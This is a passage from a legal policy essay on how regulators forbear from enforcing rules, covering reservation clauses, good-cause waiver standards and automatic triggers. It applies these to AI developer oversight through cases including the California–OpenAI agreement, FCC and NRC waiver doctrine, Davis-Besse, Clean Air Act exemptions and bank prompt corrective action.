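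Bondi wrote for the government that the president had determined that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the Act, properly read, did not infringe on his powers in those areas. She based the release of claims on the attorney general's authority to conduct and settle the government's litigation.

Legal scholars, among them Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota, objected that a president cannot set aside a statute in this way. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place. Trump did not certify this. Congress had also written the law to put national security ahead of TikTok's convenience, so it is strange to read into it an unwritten exception for the president's view of national security.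 The attorney general can settle a dispute over a company's past conduct, but these letters also covered future conduct, and the companies gave nothing in return.

These objections seem legally right to me, but they had little practical effect, partly because hardly anyone has standing to sue over a promise not to enforce. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance completed a deal that moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners.

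Apple and Google's behaviour suggests that a ban on non-enforcement promises might have made a difference. They kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order, and restored it on 13 February only once they had written assurances from Bondi. A public instruction not to enforce the law was not enough for them, because the government normally has five years to sue for civil penalties and a later attorney general might take a different view.

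But Bondi had phrased much of her assurance as a legal conclusion rather than a promise. The Act already required the attorney general to pursue enforcement after determining that a violation had occurred, and she declared that none had. A ban on promises would have to address assurances phrased this way without stopping agencies from explaining what their rules mean, which developers need to know. It could at least void any release of future claims and require officials to publish every such letter when they send it.

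### California's agreement with OpenAI

The main AI example of a reservation clause is in an agreement about corporate structure. In October 2025 OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed the plan in court. He agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

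Paragraphs 8 to 11 contain the safety terms. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A contract that OpenAI must show the attorney general gives the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. The committee can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

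The committee looks a lot like a licensing authority inside the company, with the same discretion. It may halt a dangerous model, but the agreement does not say when it must, so forbearance could begin with the committee before any public official is involved.

The attorney general himself mostly receives information. Under paragraph 18, senior company staff are available to meet with his office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee are available twice a year. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change in the company's control or mission. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but none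 of these provisions gives the attorney general a veto.

Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement closes with paragraph 28, in which the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

That reservation is useful because notice would be of little use if the attorney general had already given up his power to go to court. The agreement also includes a disclaimer, in paragraph 23, that it does not determine rights in other litigation. Together, the reservation and the disclaimer make it harder for OpenAI to argue, in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, that Bonta had settled such matters a year earlier.

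However, the wording is general and does not mention delay, or meetings at which officials learn of a problem and raise no objection. The Texas lease was better drafted on this point. If the office held quarterly meetings for three years while it knew of a breach, OpenAI could try the argument that worked for Tele2. That argument would probably fail against a public official protecting a charity.

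The agreement's larger omissions concern enforcement. It includes no duty to act on a breach, no schedule of penalties, and no public record of compliance. OpenAI must publish its own report at least once a year, but the report covers progress toward its mission, not compliance. Bonta's original bargaining power came from his ability to oppose the restructuring. Undoing the restructuring after outside investors have bought shares, perhaps on the stock market, would be far harder than blocking it in 2025.

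Paragraph 27 also lets the parties end the agreement by mutual written consent, without giving a reason or publishing the decision. A future attorney general who had reserved every right could quickly give them all up this way.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained nearly the same commitments in a parallel Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". The overlap gives some protection because leniency in California does not bind Delaware, but it could also let each office rely on the other to monitor OpenAI.

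### The first year

OpenAI met the clearest deadline, which gave it a year to have at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. He also advises the federal government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

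*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. That is a fair complaint about the agreement but not evidence of a breach, because Bonta had asked for only one more director.

The most detailed assessment comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring. Its table, completed shortly before Christiano's appointment, covers 20 commitments largely shared by the California and Delaware agreements. The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on five, "presumed compliant" on eight and potentially noncompliant on three. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

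The eight presumptions are the most revealing part because the coalition had every reason to look for breaches, yet it could not establish either compliance or a breach on these points. They cover, among other things, whether the safety committee still has its contractual approval right and whether the meetings with the attorney general take place.

Some evidence favours OpenAI. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore uses its powers at least sometimes, but the testimony did not establish which models were delayed or what the committee would do if a delay threatened a major launch.

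The dispute over staffing shows how hard a breach would be to prove. The company must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the coalition may be reading too much into his testimony. Under paragraph 13, the nonprofit's own board settles any disagreement between the two sides about what the nonprofit needs. If that board never asks for more staff, it is hard to say that the company has refused to supply them.

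The critics also question whether directors put the mission first in the decisions that preceded the Hugging Face hack. The OpenAI Foundation maintains that its safety committee governs safety and security practices across the company, and that the attorneys general helped strengthen this framework. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right without the committee's minutes. The Economic Security Project reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and adherence to the agreement were sufficient. The agreement does not require him to do so or to publish the result.

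### Why preserving a power does not deter breaches

The central argument against relying on a reservation clause has three premises:

1. A penalty deters a firm only if the firm thinks the regulator likely enough to impose it.
2. Firms estimate this likelihood mainly from what the regulator has done, and from anything that obliges it to act in future.
3. A reservation clause neither changes what the regulator has done nor obliges it to do anything.

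A non-waiver clause preserves the legal power to enforce but gives firms little reason to expect anyone to use it. Once a regulator has ignored a long run of breaches, a developer will behave much as it would have without the clause.

The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because officials leave. Even if a developer is certain that the current head of the agency will never act, it may worry about the next one, who can still pursue old breaches. In the earlier example of a $50 million gain, the developer will still comply if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that a successor will punish the breaches that come to light. If the power had lapsed through disuse, that chance would be zero.

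This is the best reply, and the TikTok episode supports it. Apple and Google declined to rely on a president's public order while a future government could still sue them.

The Apple and Google example has two limits. First, the companies faced a possible penalty in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a tiny chance of enforcement mattered. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for a violation and perhaps only a year to sue, so a developer with $50 million to gain would have little reason to worry even if a stricter official were certain to take over. Second, the power that worried Apple and Google came from the statute and its five-year time limit, and did not depend on a reservation clause. Their case therefore supports large penalties, and a ban on officials signing such powers away, more than it supports the closing sentence of the OpenAI agreement. A stricter attorney general who inherits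 that agreement will still have to prove a breach from records that OpenAI mostly holds, and then persuade a judge to choose a remedy that the agreement does not specify.

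## Good-cause requirements for waivers

If a law bans all waivers, a regulator facing a hard case will be tempted to ignore the breach and leave no record. A legislature can reduce that temptation by allowing waivers but limiting the reasons for them. Under a good-cause requirement, the regulator could excuse a developer from part of the thirty-day condition only by stating reasons that meet a set standard and that outsiders can check.

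"Good cause" also has an unrelated meaning in American law. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but they may skip this step if they have good cause to find it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. This exception applies to making general rules, not to excusing one firm from an existing rule.

### The test American courts built

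The FCC, the US communications regulator, may waive any of its rules if someone shows good cause. That wording alone would permit almost any waiver, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, has narrowed it over several decades.

The first case, *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1969), came from a station that thought the FCC was too strict. WAIT, a Chicago AM station, had to stop broadcasting at sunset so that its signal would not interfere with distant stations serving rural areas at night. It asked for a waiver, offering to build an antenna that would point its signal away from those areas. The FCC rejected the application, partly because the plan would break the rule. The court's majority pointed out that this is true of every waiver request, and ordered the FCC to reconsider and give proper reasons.

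The court saw waivers as a "safety valve" that lets an agency apply a general rule more strictly, because the agency can deal separately with the few cases the rule does not fit. But it put the burden on the applicant and required agencies to grant waivers under a known standard so that exceptions did not undermine the rule. A dissenting judge thought the FCC had looked hard enough at WAIT's request, since WAIT had admitted in its application that there would be interference across about 70,700 square miles.

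Later cases used the same reasoning against agencies that were too lenient. In 1986 the FCC held a lottery for a mobile phone licence in Portland, Maine. The winner had thirty days to prove it had financing. It sent a lender's letter that didn't state the loan's terms or show that the lender had checked the winner's credit. The FCC waived the requirement because it knew the lender's corporate family, NYNEX, and was confident the money was available.

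In *Northeast Cellular Telephone Company, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit rejected the waiver. An agency must explain why departing from the rule better serves the public interest, and identify the special circumstances clearly enough to prevent favouritism and show later applicants how the exception works. The FCC's only justification was its familiarity with a big company, and the court held that size and national reputation are not a standard. A regulator that excused a leading AI developer from the last ten days because it trusted the developer's safety team would make the same mistake.

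The third case, *NetworkIP, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), concerned a missed filing deadline. A billing company for payphone owners had until 19 May 2003 to file a formal complaint against two telecoms firms. It filed that day, but with one cheque instead of two and a fee that was $5 short for each defendant, because its lawyers had used an out-of-date rulebook. It filed correctly two weeks later. The FCC excused the delay, which preserved much of an award of about $2.8 million. The D.C. Circuit accepted that paying the owners served the public interest but found nothing special about a careless last-minute mistake. The court warned that opaque criteria would let an agency excuse the parties it likes and hold the difficult ones to the deadline.

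The FCC still applies the test. In March 2025 its staff refused a waiver to an applicant for a low-power radio station, WHKA. The applicant had cited the shortage of local FM frequencies and the public benefits of such stations, but the staff found that neither point was specific to WHKA, according to a 2026 FCC order. A circumstance is special only if it separates the applicant from others under the same rule, so an AI developer would be unlikely to get a waiver by arguing that its model will help many people.

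Courts can apply the test only if somebody sues, and the plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury, which rivals often can. When the FCC gave AirCell a two-year waiver to provide phone service on aircraft, four established carriers challenged it in *AT&T Wireless Svc, et al v. FCC* (2001), and the court sent the waiver back to the agency for a better explanation of why AirCell's system was unlikely to cause harmful interference. A developer that waited its thirty days would have a similar reason to challenge a competitor's waiver. Members of the public who might be harmed by an untested model would find it much harder to sue.

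### The nuclear regulator's version

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written its standard into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.12, titled *Specific exemptions* in the Code of Federal Regulations. An exemption must be lawful, present no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. The NRC also has to find at least one of six special circumstances:

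1. The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
2. Applying the rule here would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary for it.
3. Compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than it costs others in a similar position.
4. The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
5. The relief is temporary and the company has tried in good faith to comply.
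6. Some other important circumstance exists that the NRC did not consider when it wrote the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

This test is better for safety than the FCC's because the limit on risk is separate from the reasons for leniency. However great its hardship, a company cannot get an exemption that would be unduly dangerous. The list of grounds is still generous. Almost any company that is late but trying to comply could use the fifth, and the sixth is nearly open-ended, although staff who rely on it alone must first consult the commissioners.

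The limit on risk would be hard to apply to the thirty-day condition. When a reactor's owner asks to be excused from one rule, the NRC can usually judge the danger from everything else it knows about the plant. But the regulator learns whether a new model is dangerous through an evaluator's access to it. A developer that asks to skip the last ten days is asking officials to assess the risk without some of the evidence.

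### How often agencies say yes

Nielson surveyed nine federal agencies and interviewed officials at four of them for *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2018). The study began as a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure.

Grant rates varied widely among the agencies. The truck safety and public transport agencies granted nearly every waiver request, the alcohol and tobacco bureau granted about 85 percent, and the aviation regulator granted about three-quarters of its ordinary exemption requests. The mine safety agency received 64 petitions in 2014 and granted 23, at least in part. Grant rates alone do not show how rigorous an agency is, because mines withdrew some of the petitions that were not granted, and an agency with a well-known standard may attract only strong requests.

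The mine safety agency's procedure is a good template. A mine operator must show either that its alternative is at least as safe as the rule, or that following the rule would make that mine less safe. The agency publishes the request, takes comments (often from unions) and sends investigators. More senior officials then decide, and the operator can appeal. The process takes about nine months on average, with a faster route for urgent cases. Approved modifications usually have no end date, which makes sense for a physical change to a mine but would not for an AI model that changes every few weeks.

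The agencies also varied in how many of their decisions they published. The mine agency posts all of them, while the alcohol and tobacco bureau publishes almost none because of tax confidentiality. Hardly anyone had challenged any of these decisions in court. Aviation officials could recall one lawsuit, which ended without a ruling.

Agencies were much less willing to discuss breaches they had let pass, and four of the nine did not answer that part of the survey. The truck safety agency reported that it conducted almost 8,000 investigations in the 2016 financial year, found violations in nearly all of them, and issued about 4,400 formal claims. It accepted that not acting in the other 3,000 or more cases could count as prosecutorial discretion. The nine agencies chose to respond and defined "waiver" differently, so these figures do not describe the government as a whole. But they suggest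 that formal waivers may be a small part of the leniency firms receive.

ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) followed that December with nonbinding recommendations. It advised agencies to set standards for waivers, treat similar firms alike, explain decisions in writing and publish them where practicable. It also advised agencies that keep granting similar waivers to consider changing the rule, which was Nielson's main recommendation too.

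The final ACUS recommendation was also milder than the committee's first proposal. A September 2017 draft covered decisions to overlook past violations as well as waivers, and recommended that waivers generally last only for a limited time. The final text omits past violations and recommends only that agencies announce how long a waiver lasts, "even if indefinite". A regulator could therefore follow it fully while granting permanent waivers and continuing to close files on breaches without explanation.

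### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that tubes passing through the lid of a reactor vessel had cracked at a nuclear plant. It asked the operators of similar reactors to shut down and inspect their tubes by 31 December, or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the two sides agreed on mid-February as a compromise.

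In March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch-thick steel lid. Boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, probably for years, and eaten through the lid to a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined the NRC's decision. The NRC had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, so it used guidance on amending licences. Staff first concluded that several of the safety factors in that guidance were not met, and the records do not show why they changed their minds. For more than a year, the NRC gave no rationale for its decision. The GAO concluded that it could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable.

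The NRC and GAO also disagreed about the risk. GAO used a figure from the NRC's own assessment, under which possible cracking raised the yearly frequency of core damage by about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 18,500. That was above the level the NRC normally accepted. In its reply, the NRC (2004) called this an intermediate step. The plant would run for only about seven weeks past the deadline, or 0.13 of a year, so the NRC multiplied by that fraction and reported about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was acceptable. (The multiplication gives roughly 7 × 10⁻⁶, still below the NRC's usual limit of 10⁻⁵.)

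The NRC is right that seven weeks of danger carry less risk than a year. But if a regulator spreads the risk over a year, it can approve almost any hazard for a short enough time. A fault ten times as dangerous would have passed for a delay of five days. The method is also misleading if the operator asks for another extension, because the risks add up. GAO's consultants had a more basic objection, that the estimate ignored corrosion of the lid.

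The NRC replied that it had relied on what FirstEnergy told it about cleaning the lid, and that six similar plants had leaked without any corrosion. The agency was entitled to expect accurate information. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Still, the NRC's own inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air monitors without recognising what they meant. The agency had also rated the company a "good performer", which led to fewer inspections and questions.

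The NRC's inspector general was harsher, concluding in December 2002 that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before they would act. In its reply to GAO, the NRC disputed part of this account. It said there had been no legal objection to the draft order, so it had not dropped the order for lack of legal grounds.

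A good-cause requirement would have helped with some of this. If the staff had needed to publish their reasons before the deadline, they would have had to explain how the plant met safety factors it had failed to meet a few weeks earlier. FirstEnergy would also have had to prove that waiting was safe. But the written reasons would still have included the company's false account of the lid, just as NASA's recorded waivers before the Challenger accident contained a mistaken theory about the O-rings. The NRC also fairly pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. The delay did not create the hole, but it kept the reactor running with a damaged lid for another seven weeks.

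### Clean Air Act exemptions in 2025

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time if the technology needed to comply is unavailable and the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used the power before 2025.

That March the EPA opened an email address for companies that wanted an exemption. In April President Trump exempted at least 66 coal-fired power plants from limits on mercury and other pollutants that the EPA had tightened the year before. In July he exempted more than 100 other sites, including chemical plants and facilities that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Later in the year he also exempted copper smelting and coke ovens.

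The proclamations addressed both conditions, stating that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form and that the country's security depended on reliable electricity, chemicals or medical supplies. But each proclamation gave the same reasons for every plant on an attached list. The reasons for the coal plants are particularly hard to accept, because the EPA had found in 2024 that most of them already met the new limit on particles. Some plants may have had a real technical problem, but the proclamation did not identify them.

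Environmental and community groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025, arguing that the technology plainly existed, and later challenged other exemptions. Unlike the FCC's opponents, they cannot simply ask a judge whether the president's reasons were arbitrary, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the main statute on judicial review. They have to show that he exceeded his power. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 limits for coal plants, which turned temporary relief for named plants into a permanent change.

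These exemptions had a statutory standard, published reasons and an expiry date, but they still excused dozens of plants. The standard did not require separate findings for each plant, and courts hesitate to examine the reasons of the official who made the decision. An AI statute that let a president waive testing "in the interests of national security" would have the same weaknesses, especially since almost any frontier model can be described as important to competition with China.

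### Developers that change their own rules

SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its safety framework instead of seeking a waiver, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within thirty days. The developer must give reasons but does not have to show good cause, because nobody has to approve the justification and the statute does not define an adequate one. The thirty days start when the change is made, so the public may learn the reasons only after the developer has begun to act on the new version.

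Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows what such a justification might look like, although that policy was voluntary and separate from the framework the company keeps for SB 53. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In the revision, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise to pause but kept a narrower commitment to delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

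Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the science of evaluation had turned out too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. It also argued that governments had been slow to regulate, and that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, the world might end up less safe. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and a public plan for improving safety.

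These are serious arguments, and Anthropic published them instead of quietly missing its own targets. They would mostly fail as grounds for a waiver, because competition and uncertain tests affect every frontier developer and have no obvious end date. They are instead reasons to change a general rule. In ordinary regulation, a firm would have to persuade a legislature or agency to make that change, but here Anthropic itself decided whether to keep its promise.

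Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included something closer to a waiver clause. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

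### The SANDBOX Act and Article 46

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would let an AI company ask the White House science office to have a federal regulation waived or modified for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce those risks. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to object, and if it did not respond, it would be treated as having no objection. If the agency rejected the request, the company could appeal to the science office.

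The bill requires an application, a written agreement and reports to Congress. But it reverses the most important feature of WAIT Radio, because an agency too overworked to respond in time helps the applicant. It would also give an office whose job includes promoting AI the power to overrule a specialist safety regulator. Ten years is longer than large language models have been commercial products. The bill covers only federal regulations, so it would not affect SB 53, but it would matter if a federal agency adopted something like the thirty-day condition.

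Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a much narrower waiver. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider normally has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A national authority may let a specific system onto its country's market for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, and must inform the Commission and other member states, which have fifteen days to object.

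Under Article 46, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs. The article does not apply to general-purpose models as such, and it will have little practical use until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. But its basic idea suits the thirty-day condition well, because the developer may finish the test later but may not skip it.

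### A model clause

The clause below combines the mine agency's two grounds with the unfinished assessment in Article 46. The numbers are judgements, and a drafter could reasonably choose others.

1. The regulator may let a developer release one named model before the thirty days end only if the developer applies in writing and proves one of two things. Either waiting would leave the public less safe than an earlier release, or an event that the developer did not cause and could not have planned for has interrupted the evaluator's access, and a substitute test gives at least the same assurance.
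2. Lost revenue, a competitor's release, and the developer's size or reputation are not grounds.
3. A senior executive must certify the facts. Before deciding, the regulator must obtain the evaluator's own account and record any disagreement among its staff.
4. The regulator must give written reasons specific to the model. If it has not replied, the developer has no waiver.
5. The waiver must set substitute safeguards, such as a limited group of users, and the evaluator must complete the missing days after release. A waiver may not cover publishing a model's weights.
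6. The waiver expires after thirty days. The head of the agency may renew it once, on new evidence, for no more than thirty days.
7. The regulator must publish the decision before the release. It may withhold technical details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but not the developer's name, the ground, the number of missing days or the expiry date.
8. After three waivers on similar facts within a year, the regulator must propose a change to the condition or publish its reasons for keeping it.

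The ban on publishing weights follows from the expiry date, since a developer could not take back downloaded weights when the waiver ended.

### Three requests

Suppose a developer discovers that attackers can make its current model reveal customers' private data. It has a corrected version, which counts as a new model, and the evaluator has had it for two days. The first ground fits, since each day of delay exposes more data. The regulator should ask the evaluator whether the correction works and whether the new version can do anything dangerous that the old one could not. If the answers are reassuring, the regulator can grant the waiver the same day, and the evaluator finishes its work over the next 28 days. The developer may not add new features to the patch, because the danger justifies releasing only the correction. If such requests arrive every month, under paragraph 8 the regulator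 should lean towards an open exemption for narrow security fixes.

The second developer has reached day 20 when a rival releases a competing model. It has an obvious reason to request a waiver, since it expects to lose $50 million by waiting, but paragraph 2 clearly allows the regulator to refuse. A well-advised developer would make a better argument under the first ground, that its model is safer than the rival's and the public will benefit if users switch. That might be true, but every developer could make the same claim, and the evaluator is still testing whether the model is safe. If the rival broke the condition, the regulator should act against the rival. If the rival is abroad and beyond the regulator's reach, legislators may need to reconsider the condition for everyone.

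In the third case, a cyberattack shuts the evaluator down on day 18, and the evaluator expects to stay closed for a month. The developer did not cause this, so it can apply on the second ground, but it still needs a substitute test. If a second qualified evaluator can take over using the first one's notes, the regulator might allow release after a further week, provided the new evaluator confirms that it can finish the remaining tests in that time. If no one else can do the work, the regulator should refuse the waiver. This is harsh, since the delay isn't the developer's fault, but the model's testing would still be incomplete. The regulator also needs to check the cause, because a developer could create an emergency itself by withholding passwords or not paying its evaluator. Paragraph 3 therefore requires the evaluator's own account.

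### Boilerplate, secrecy and silence

Written reasons for waivers can become formulaic. The FCC justified its waiver over the $5 error by citing "the unique circumstances here", but that phrase does not show that the circumstances were unique. The proclamations on air pollution repeated much the same sentences for different industries. Agencies also have a legitimate reason to keep criteria loose. Officials who supervise employee benefits told Nielson that an application may depend on one small detail, and that rigid criteria could lead them to grant bad requests and refuse good ones.

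The model clause lets officials use judgement about details but requires facts that are hard to copy from one decision to the next, such as the evaluator's account of what remains untested. It also excludes the excuses that developers are most likely to offer. Officials could still write a bland paragraph around those facts, and a court would probably notice only if a competitor sued. Publishing the decisions would at least let competitors compare them and see whether one developer keeps getting relief that others do not.

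The objection about secrecy is stronger for security flaws than for trade secrets. A notice explaining exactly how to extract private data would help attackers, so the regulator should withhold the method until most users have the corrected version, but it can publish the rest. SB 53 already allows developers to remove sensitive details from safety frameworks in a similar way, if they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

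Publicity may also discourage companies from applying. When Nielson wrote, companies had used one of the consumer finance regulator's two public relief programmes once and the other never. Officials suspected, but were not sure, that companies disliked the scrutiny. Losing a few applications is acceptable for a safety condition, because a developer that does not want to explain its request in public can wait the thirty days.

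The bigger danger is that the developer will ask the regulator to overlook the early release instead of applying for a waiver. An official needs evidence, a signature and a public notice to grant a waiver under the clause, but none of these to ignore a release that comes ten days early, and American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. The clause can make inaction less useful to the developer by providing that only a published waiver excuses an early release. A developer that relied on a friendly official's inaction would then still be in breach, and the official's successor could fine it.

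## Automatic triggers and deadlines

A regulator bound by a good-cause requirement can still choose to ignore a breach. An automatic trigger removes that choice by requiring the regulator to take a set action when a measurable event occurs. The best-known example is from American banking, where Congress adopted triggers in 1991 after a decade of forbearance ended badly.

### The savings-and-loan crisis

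American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages of up to thirty years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers, and hundreds became insolvent. The federal deposit insurance fund could not afford to close them all. Regulators relaxed capital standards, let thrifts use accounting methods that hid losses, and hoped that lower interest rates would rescue the industry.

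The thrifts that regulators closed or sold between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average. An insolvent lender has a strong reason to gamble during that time. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million, has assets of $95 million, and makes a loan with an even chance of gaining $15 million or losing $25 million. The loan loses $5 million on average. But if it succeeds, the owners have $10 million where they had nothing, and if it fails, the insurer's loss grows from $5 million to $30 million.

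Interest rates did fall, but by then many thrifts had moved into risky property lending. The insurance fund became insolvent, and Congress abolished it in August 1989. The failures cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Regulators had described forbearance as a way to help weak lenders recover, but after the crisis the word became a term of criticism.

Forbearance may also have harmed the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states with more and less regulatory forbearance. To separate the effect of forbearance from that of local conditions, it uses differences in how widely a particular bank charter had spread in the 1800s. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then larger declines after 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the 1990–91 recession.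 That is a large claim to base on one historical accident, but the boom and bust are consistent with the incentive to gamble.

### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", now in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators set most of the thresholds. The table gives the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets, but banks must also meet ratios that weight assets by risk.

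| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | No dividend that would take the bank below 4% |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days; no dividends; limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one listed measure, such as forcing the bank to raise capital or merge; no executive bonuses without approval |
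| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Receivership or another justified action within 90 days |

Some of these restrictions bind the bank directly. An undercapitalised bank that expands without an accepted plan breaks the law even if its regulator has sent it nothing.

In the lowest category, the regulator must normally appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why that would better limit losses and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, agrees in writing. This exception lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new decision.

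A second deadline limits these renewals. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception requires the bank to have positive net worth, follow its recovery plan, show sustainable earnings or an upward trend, and reduce its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail. Since 1991, officials have therefore had to repeatedly approve in writing any decision to keep such a bank open, which they could do for insolvent thrifts in the 1980s simply by not acting.

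### What delay still cost

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of these rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported that every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action still caused a loss, and that these losses were similar to those from other failed banks. The comparison leaves out any banks that the process saved, so it does not prove the triggers useless, but they did not achieve their main purpose of closing banks before the insurer lost money.

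Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated how much the FDIC would have saved by closing failing banks earlier. For 433 banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014, they worked out when each would have closed under stricter measures of capital that take more account of loans borrowers had stopped repaying. On average, the banks fell below 2 percent on these measures 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole worked. Closing them at that point could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the FDIC's estimated cost of $49.8 billion.

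That figure is an upper estimate. It depends on what the FDIC could have recovered by selling the banks earlier, in the middle of a crisis. It also covers only banks that eventually closed, and the same rule might have shut others that would have recovered. Still, all of these delays happened while prompt corrective action was in force. A bank that was slow to recognize bad loans could stay above the official threshold for months after its real capital was gone. Cole and White therefore want regulators to make banks write down bad loans sooner, so that the existing trigger operates earlier.

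### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching a capital trigger. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, mostly through uninsured deposits from technology companies. Like the thrifts, it invested short-term deposits in long-term assets, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

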